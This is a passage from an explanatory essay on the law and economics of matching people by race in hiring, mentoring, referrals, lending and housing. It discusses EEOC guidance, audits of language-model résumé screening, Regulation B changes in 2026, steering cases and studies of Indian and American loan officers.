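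Both employers therefore had expert support, but only Illinois had evidence that its opponents left unanswered. Illinois had also given one post to a man who wanted it, while New York had moved officers against their will. The jury instruction in the New York case makes the comparison less clear. The trial judge told jurors to ask whether the transfers were "necessary" for public safety. The appeals court doubted that this was the right question and said that a different instruction might well have led to a different verdict, but the city had never objected to it.

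*Wittmer* may also be weaker now. In the 2023 Harvard case, the Supreme Court said it had recognised only two interests strong enough to justify racial classifications by government: remedying specific past discrimination and preventing imminent danger in prisons, such as a race riot. Making a boot camp work better does not fit easily into either category. A private company could not have used Illinois's argument anyway, because Title VII has no equivalent defence for race. In the New York case, only one of the 24 officers, who had lost a specialism in domestic violence work, won under Title VII. *Muldrow* would now make that claim easier for the others.

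### Mentors and staff groups

Employers also pair staff with one another, often to help people from groups that are scarce in senior posts. In March 2025 the EEOC and the Justice Department issued a one-page document on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes, *What To Do If You Experience Discrimination Related to DEI*. It lists exclusion from mentoring or sponsorship as possible discrimination, along with staff groups that admit only certain races or one sex. A longer companion document adds work assignments to the list, according to Constangy's *7 tips for employers about DEI programs*. National Law Review quotes the companion document's statement that client preference is no defence to race discrimination.

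A mentoring scheme open only to Black employees is the most clearly open to legal challenge, and since *Ames* a white employee whom it excludes has to prove no more than anyone else. A scheme that is open to everyone but pairs people by race can still be unequal if the racial mix of mentors differs from that of juniors. If a firm has 18 white and two Black senior mentors for 30 white and ten Black juniors, pairing by race gives each Black mentor five juniors and each white mentor fewer than two. A Black junior then gets about a third as much of a mentor's time as a white junior, and the two Black mentors do far more unpaid work than their white colleagues.

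Juniors could instead choose from profiles that describe each mentor's career and what the mentor is willing to discuss, such as being the only Black person on a team. A Black junior who wants a mentor with that experience could find one without the firm sorting anyone by race.

The 2025 document also says that separating staff by race for training may be unlawful even if each group receives the same content. This is close to the argument the EEOC lost in the AutoZone case. The document creates no new law. Jim Paretti, a lawyer writing for the employment law firm Littler, noted that an agency head can issue such papers without a vote of the commissioners, and the EEOC's chair has called both papers non-binding. But she cited them when she reminded Fortune 500 companies of their duties as employers, in Lucas (2026), *Reminder of Title VII Obligations Related to DEI Initiatives*.

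The EEOC has also sued a beverage company that held a two-day offsite event for women only (Morgan Lewis, *Full Quorum at the EEOC Brings Increased Activity*, 2026). In June 2026 it withdrew its 1979 guidance on voluntary affirmative action, which Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) counts among the main texts employers had relied on. Supreme Court decisions allowing some voluntary plans still stand, but they would not necessarily protect a match. The judges in Knight's case distinguished a plan to correct racial imbalance from an assignment based on a belief about rapport, and pairing mentors by race is often based on that belief.

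### Referrals and "culture fit"

A company that hires people its employees already know can match new staff to existing staff by race without considering race. Okafor first circulated a model of this process in 2020 and set it out in *Seeing Through Color Blindness* (2025). In his example, two majority employees and one minority employee meet six majority and three minority applicants. An employee and an applicant have a two-in-three chance of forming a tie if they are from the same group and a one-in-three chance if they are not. On average, this produces 14 ties, four of them with minority applicants. Minority applicants therefore make up a third of the applicants but receive less than 29 per cent of the ties, and so of the referrals.

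The arithmetic here is the same as for an even-handed match rule, with current staff as the counterpart pool. A majority applicant has a 5/9 chance of a tie with a randomly chosen employee and a minority applicant has a 4/9 chance, which is 0.8 times as high. The effect can also compound. If the company hired only through referrals and each group of recruits replaced the last, the minority's share of staff would fall from 33 per cent to 29, then settle at about 27, even with an unchanged mix of applicants.

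Okafor estimated that this effect alone produces a gap of up to 3.2 per cent in expected wages between white and Black workers, and called the estimate a lower bound. He relied on a national survey of adolescents' friendships, which are only a rough guide to adults' job contacts. In his model, the disadvantage shrinks or disappears if the minority group has enough extra ties or is more closely knit.

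"Culture fit" works in a similar way. For a 2012 study, the sociologist Lauren Rivera interviewed 120 people who hired for elite American banks, law firms and consultancies, and found that they often favoured applicants who shared their own hobbies, backgrounds and manner. A program can automate this by scoring how closely an applicant resembles current staff. Suppose it infers race from hobbies and colleges, in effect recording +1 for a white person and −1 for a Black person. On a team that is 80 per cent white and 20 per cent Black, the average is 0.6. If the program scores resemblance by multiplying each applicant's number by that average, white applicants get 0.6 and Black applicants get −0.6.

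The program compares every applicant with the same team, so the match becomes a plain preference for white applicants. In a home-care company, a worker who scores badly with one client may score well with another, but an applicant who scores badly on culture fit has no other team to try at that employer.

### Audits of hiring software

Several audits in 2025 tested whether language models treat applicants differently by race or sex. Jiafu An and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned social identities. The models scored women higher than similar men and Black men lower than similar white men. The researchers estimated that these differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points.

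Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks made their test more realistic by adding company names, descriptions of company culture from careers pages, and instructions to accept only the best applicants. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 per cent, in favour of Black and female applicants. Simple instructions not to discriminate had removed such differences in plainer tests but no longer did. Companies have since replaced many of the models in both audits, so the size and even the direction of these effects may have changed.

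Neither audit tests matching directly, because neither gave the model the race or sex of a recruiter, team or client. The closest detail was a culture statement from a careers page, which doesn't describe who works there. A test of matching would have to vary the race or sex of both the applicant and the manager and compare all four pairings.

In a 2025 simulation of hiring for 24 occupations, Jiannan Xu and colleagues found that language models preferred résumés that the same model had written. Applicants who used the evaluator's own model were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own. The comparison did not involve race or sex, but it shows that a model can favour text like its own without being instructed to. Recruiters can overrule the model, though Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that people tend to follow a computer's advice, sometimes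 to reduce their own responsibility.

The main American lawsuit over screening software also concerns applicants as a group. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, says that employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than a hundred jobs, once at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claim that Workday had intentionally discriminated but let the disparate-impact claims continue. She held that the company could be liable as an agent of the employers that had delegated part of their hiring to it. In July 2025 she extended the nationwide collective action over age discrimination to applicants screened by Workday's newer HiredScore tools.

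None of those orders decided whether the software discriminates. But the ruling on agency could affect anyone who sells matching tools, because a worker who gets fewer shifts under a scheduling program might be able to sue its maker as well as the employer.

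## Lending and the race of borrower, officer and neighbourhood

A bank that pairs loan officers with borrowers by race is assigning work by race, so an officer who loses commission as a result can sue under Title VII. Borrowers are customers, so they have to rely on other laws, mainly the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974.

A lender can compare an applicant's race with that of the loan officer, the people living around the property, or the people the applicant deals with. Software that assigns applications to officers could make the first comparison. American lenders must ask most home-loan applicants their race for federal reporting, and as employers they usually know their officers' race too. A program that has both records and sends each application to the officer most likely to close the loan could learn to assign Black applicants to Black officers. For most other consumer loans, the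 law stops lenders from asking about race, so the program would have to infer the applicant's race from surnames and addresses.

A neighbourhood match raises a white applicant's score for a home in a white area and a Black applicant's score for a home in a Black area. Software that recommends homes could learn to match this way from decades of segregated purchases. Redlining, in which a lender marks down every home in a Black area, is not matching, because it treats the area the same way whoever applies. People connected to an applicant, such as friends and co-signers, can also affect a score if the lender looks at their records.

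### What the credit law covers

The Act forbids creditors to discriminate against an applicant, in any aspect of a credit transaction, on the basis of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because the applicant receives public assistance. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applies the Act through rules called Regulation B and publishes official comments on what they mean.

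CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2* extends the protection to the characteristics of people with whom an applicant associates. A lender may not turn someone down because of their dealings with members of a certain religion, the national origin of tenants in the building being financed, or the race of people living near the property. A white applicant who is refused a mortgage because her neighbours would be Black can therefore complain without showing that the lender would have treated a Black applicant differently, which avoids the difficulty that Holcomb's case raised under Title VII.

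The comment may not cover the race of the loan officer, whom the applicant did not choose to associate with, but a match still fails the flip test on the applicant's own race. Under another comment, age is the only protected characteristic a statistical credit score may use, and the score may not count old age against anyone. A score that includes a "same race" flag breaks this rule.

Regulation B's basic ban on discrimination also applies to companies that never lend but regularly refer applicants to lenders or choose lenders for them, such as car dealers and estate agents. A website that matches borrowers with lenders could therefore be liable for discrimination in its own rankings.

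### Contacts and co-signers

A patent granted to Facebook in 2015 describes a lender that looks up the credit ratings of an applicant's friends and continues processing the application only if their average reaches a minimum. In 2008 American Express cut an Atlanta businessman's credit limit from $10,800 to $3,800, and told him that other customers of shops he had used had poor repayment records. Under the comment, a person "associates" with friends, but probably not with strangers who use the same shops.

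Under the wording of the comment, such a score would be unlawful if it counted how many of an applicant's friends were Black, or gave points for friends of the applicant's own race. A score that uses only the friends' repayment records is harder to challenge. For example, suppose that 10 per cent of white adults and 20 per cent of Black adults in a city have a late payment on file, and that 80 per cent of each person's friends are of their own race. On average, 12 per cent of a white applicant's friends will have a late payment, against 18 per cent of a Black applicant's. If the score drops two points for each percentage point, the Black applicant loses 12 more points on average, even if both applicants have identical records. The gap would disappear if everyone's friends were half white and half Black.

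Checking a co-signer's records raises a similar problem to checking a friend's, but the lender has a much better reason to do it, because a co-signer promises to repay the loan if the borrower does not. The co-signer's income and debts are relevant, but their race is not. If a lender wants a co-signer, Regulation B also stops it from insisting on the applicant's spouse. A friend has made no promise to repay, so a lender could justify using a friend's records only by showing that the friend's late payments predict the applicant's own. Whether the law requires the lender to show this now depends on the dispute over disparate impact.

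### Steering buyers to neighbourhoods

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 bans steering, which means guiding people towards areas where their own group already lives and away from others. Steering matches buyers to areas by group, and it can be even-handed, because an agent can steer white buyers to white areas as readily as Black buyers to Black areas.

The company sued in *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982) ran two apartment complexes outside Richmond, Virginia, one mostly white and one integrated. A fair-housing group sent testers, who pose as renters to check how landlords treat them. The company repeatedly told Sylvia Coleman, who was Black, that the mostly white complex had no vacancies, but told Kent Willis, a white tester, that it had some. The Supreme Court held that Coleman could sue even though she never wanted an apartment, because the Fair Housing Act gives everyone a right to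 truthful information about what is available. Willis could not sue on that ground because he had been told the truth. The Court also let both testers try to show that steering renters by race had deprived them of the benefits of living in an integrated area, which can harm white residents too.

The ruling decided who could sue and left open whether the company had broken the law. It is useful for software because testers carry out a flip test. For example, a fair-housing group could create two accounts that differ only in signs of race and compare the homes a website shows them.

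It also matters whether the buyer asked for the area. In a 1990 case brought by the Chicago suburb of Bellwood, the Seventh Circuit reasoned that an agent who shows buyers homes in the areas they asked to see is not treating them differently by race. Likewise, a website can show homes only in the district a buyer searches for. It has a weaker defence if it reorders the results of a citywide search based on what other buyers of the same race chose.

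Software can sort people by race without asking their race. *Racial categories in machine learning* (Benthall, 2018) describes Facebook's "ethnic affinity" categories, which the company derived from the pages and posts people engaged with. The news organisation ProPublica found that advertisers could use these categories to keep housing advertisements from Black, Hispanic and Asian users. Facebook replied that affinity was not the same as race and later withdrew the feature, but other researchers found that advertisers could still discriminate in other ways.

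### Quotas meant to mix

Starrett City, a development of nearly 6,000 apartments in Brooklyn, used race for the opposite purpose, to keep the development mixed. Its managers aimed for a population about 64 per cent white, 22 per cent Black and 8 per cent Hispanic, because they feared that white tenants would leave if the white share fell too far. When a tenant moved out, the managers offered the apartment to an applicant of a similar race or national origin.

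Starrett City's racial quotas mainly disadvantaged Black applicants. If 200 white and 200 Black people had applied for 100 vacancies, 32 per cent of the white applicants and 11 per cent of the Black applicants would have received an apartment. The federal government sued, and in *United States v. Starrett City Associates* (1988) the Second Circuit held by two votes to one that the quotas violated the Fair Housing Act. The majority accepted that some race-conscious measures might be lawful if they were temporary and remedied past discrimination or opened housing to minorities. Starrett City's quotas had no end date and limited how many Black people could move in. The dissenting judge thought that a law passed to end segregation should not forbid a landlord to preserve integration.

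The case is a warning to designers who want to fix a recommender that segregates. Software that lowers the scores of same-race pairs is still matching by race, only with a negative weight, and a person who loses a home as a result has lost it because of race. It is safer to widen people's choices than to restrict them. In 1991 the Seventh Circuit allowed a housing group to market homes in mostly Black areas especially to white buyers, because Black buyers could still buy them.

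### Officers and borrowers in India

*Cultural Proximity and Loan Outcomes* (Fisman, Paravisini and Vig, *American Economic Review*, 2017) provides the best evidence on matching borrowers with loan officers. It examined a large state-owned Indian bank's loans to 2.9 million people between 1999 and 2005. The bank moved its branch heads about every two years, always away from their home towns, to prevent corruption. A typical move was 250 kilometres, so a new head was unlikely to know any of the customers.

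The researchers divided people into nine groups: five minority religions and the four official caste categories among Hindus. They compared lending to the same group at the same branch before and after a change of head, allowing for trends in that group's borrowing across the district. This mattered because a new branch head belonged to the same group as the last one more often than chance would predict. Lending to a group changed as soon as its match with the head changed, with no sign of a trend beforehand.

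New lending to a group increased when the branch head belonged to that group, though the size of the increase is less certain than its direction. The paper gives it as 6.5 per cent in the introduction but as 6.5 percentage points of the branch's new lending in the results. The second figure is a much larger increase, since the average group received 11.6 per cent of a branch's new lending. The effect also fell by about half when the researchers gave more weight to groups with more borrowers, and it was much larger for most religious minorities than for castes.

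Matched borrowers also repaid better. A year after a new loan, 8.6 per cent of borrowers were more than 60 days late on a payment, and a match lowered that figure by 0.6 percentage points. Matched borrowers put up about four rupees less in collateral for every 100 they owed. Interest rates did not change, because headquarters set them.

Fisman and colleagues concluded that shared background more likely helped officers to judge borrowers than led them to favour their own group, since favouritism should have produced worse loans. Loan sizes varied more within matched groups, as they would if officers could better tell strong applicants from weak ones. Matched loans continued to perform better after the officer had left, which suggests that officers had not been hiding bad debts by lending more to the same people. The effect was slightly stronger where the bank had the only branch in the district,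 so officers were not just winning good customers from rivals. The researchers could not rule out favouritism that had no downside for the officer.

*Experience of Communal Conflicts and Inter-group Lending* (Fisman, Sarkar and colleagues, 2018), a later study of Indian lending, compares Hindu officers who had lived through serious religious riots before joining the bank with other Hindu officers. Those who had lived through riots lent relatively less to Muslims, and their Muslim borrowers defaulted less. Bias explains both findings. If an officer accepts a default risk of up to 12 per cent from Hindus but only up to 6 per cent from Muslims, the Muslims who get loans will on average be safer borrowers than the Hindus. A low default rate can therefore reflect either an officer's knowledge of matched borrowers or prejudice against unmatched ones, so a bank also has to look at how much its officers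 lend.

### Brokers and officers in the United States

American researchers have no comparable rotation to study. *Does Borrower and Broker Race Affect the Cost of Mortgage Credit?* (Brent Ambrose, James Conklin and Luis Lopez, 2021) examines loans that a subprime lender made through independent brokers before the 2008 financial crisis. Minority borrowers who used a white broker paid more in fees than similar white borrowers, and the premium varied with the broker's race.

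Brokers at that time had wide freedom to set their fees, unlike officers at the Indian bank, who could not change the interest rate. Since 2011 federal rules have barred lenders from paying brokers more for putting a borrower into a more expensive loan, so the gap may be different now. Lenders can also address the problem directly by setting fixed fees or reviewing the fees brokers charge. Pairing Black borrowers with Black brokers would leave brokers who overcharge free to overcharge other borrowers.

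In *The Impact of Minority Representation at Mortgage Lenders* (working paper 2022, *Journal of Finance* 2025), Scott Frame and colleagues linked mortgage applications to the employed loan officers who handled them. They found too few minority officers for the number of minority borrowers. Minority applicants were less likely than white applicants to complete an application, win approval and take up the loan. These gaps were smaller when the officer was also from a minority, and the resulting loans defaulted less often. Borrowers partly choose their officers, so the comparison is less reliable than the Indian one, but the repayment results are consistent. The completion finding is especially useful to lenders because they can offer every applicant help with the paperwork.

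### Why repayment does not settle the question

LSE's *Do religion and caste impact loan outcomes in India* (2013), a blog post on the Indian research, suggested that "a bit of discrimination may not be a bad thing" because social connections can improve transactions. Under American law, that benefit is not a defence for a lender that openly matches people by race, just as accurate statistics were not a defence for the employer in *Manhart*. The credit rules also bar the use of race, even in a statistically sound score.

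The gains from matching also depend on how many officers each group has. Muslims were 6.3 per cent of the Indian bank's borrowers, but no religious minority supplied more than 2.1 per cent of its branch heads. Most Muslim borrowers would never have had a Muslim officer, while most Hindus had a Hindu one. The American Economic Association's *When bankers and borrowers come from the same culture, does everybody win?* (2017) suggests that a bank might keep officers in place for longer where they share the dominant local culture. That could raise profits and would prolong the majority's advantage. Fisman drew a different lesson, that banks should hire more minority officers.

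Unequal matching can bias a credit score even if the score leaves out whether borrower and officer match. Suppose every group defaults at 8.0 per cent with an officer of its own group and at 8.6 per cent with any other. If 90 per cent of the majority and 2 per cent of a minority get a matching officer, their default rates will be about 8.1 and 8.6 per cent. A model trained on those records without the officer's identity will treat the minority as riskier, although the two groups are equally creditworthy. A statistician could correct this by including the match in the analysis and then predicting risk as if all applicants had a matching officer, or none did. But this requires race data, which most consumer lenders cannot collect, and a score that used race directly would break the rule on scoring variables.

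A lender does better to find out what the matched officers know. They may understand how a family trade earns money through the year, recognise a local employer, or speak a language in which the applicant can explain a missed payment. Bank records can show seasonal income, and rent records can show that someone who has never borrowed pays reliably. A lender can ask every applicant for both. It can also list the questions that successful officers ask and have all its officers ask them.

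Software could copy this knowledge only if it helped officers choose borrowers. If people repaid because they did not want to let down an officer from their own community, no model could reproduce that. The Indian loans continued to do better after the officer left, which fits better with officers having chosen borrowers well. But borrowers might also have felt pressure from neighbours who shared the officer's background, so a lender should test any substitute on new loans before relying on it.

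### Regulation B in December 2026

CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on 22 April, rewrote the rules on disparate impact, on discouraging applicants and on special purpose credit programmes. The agency received about 64,500 comments and adopted its proposal unchanged. The changes take effect on 21 July, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B* by NCLC, a consumer law group that opposes them.

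Since 1977 the regulation had accepted disparate-impact claims because congressional committees, in their reports on the Act, told courts to follow employment cases such as *Griggs*. The CFPB now says that the Act does not allow these claims because, unlike Title VII, its text has no wording about effects. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows them. Supporters of the old rule can answer that Congress left it alone for almost fifty years, and that the Court gave weight to similar inaction in the *Inclusive Communities* housing case.

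Under the new comment on proxies, a neutral input still breaks the rules if someone designed or applied it intending to help or harm people because of a protected characteristic. A lender that scores friends' late payments to keep out Black applicants is therefore still liable, but on the agency's reading, one that uses the score only because it is profitable is not, even though the Black applicant in the earlier example loses the same 12 points.

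The rule on discouragement has also been narrowed to cover only statements that would lead a reasonable person to expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected characteristic. Encouraging one group to apply no longer counts as discouraging others, so a lender could advertise loans for homes in Black areas only to Black people without breaking this rule. The rule also does not bar a lender from telling buyers to check a neighbourhood's schools and crime figures. The Fair Housing Act could still apply if the lender's software gave that advice only to white buyers looking in Black areas.

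Special purpose credit programmes were the main lawful way for a lender to consider race openly. Eligibility depends on the borrower alone, so these programmes are not match features. Under the old rule, a company could limit a programme to people who shared a protected characteristic if they would otherwise probably be refused credit or get worse terms. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. They may still use other characteristics, such as religion, if they have evidence that each borrower would have been refused because of that characteristic. The ban does not cover programmes run by nonprofits or authorised by law, though other laws against racial discrimination still apply to them.

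The law is less clear on programmes defined by neighbourhood. In 2022 Bank of America offered mortgages without a down payment in certain Black and Hispanic areas of five cities, to buyers of any race. The new ban refers to the race "of the applicant", which does not obviously cover the race of the neighbours. But the older comment treats neighbours' race as a protected characteristic, so a lender that chose areas on that basis would seem to need the evidence for each borrower.

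The CFPB withdrew its 2020 advice on special purpose credit programmes in June (Lee 2026, *CFPB rescinds 2020 advisory opinion affecting SPCP offerings*). In August, seven federal agencies rescinded a 2022 statement that had encouraged lenders to offer these programmes (Volkova 2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*). Some banks had already closed theirs, according to *Banks ended aid to minority borrowers before official ban* (Place 2026).

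On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued in federal court in Massachusetts to overturn all three changes (Rouzer 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). This is the second challenge to the rule (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*). Neither case has a reported ruling, and the rule remains in force as of early December 2026. The CFPB wrote the rule's parts to stand separately, so a court could restore disparate-impact claims and leave the ban on race-based programmes in place.

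Even if the plaintiffs win, some applicants rejected in the meantime might not benefit, because the Act protects lenders who followed an official rule in good faith, even if a court later finds the rule invalid. Mortgage applicants can also use the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans and still allows disparate-impact claims. Someone refused a car loan because of friends' late payments has no such alternative in federal law and would have to rely on state law.
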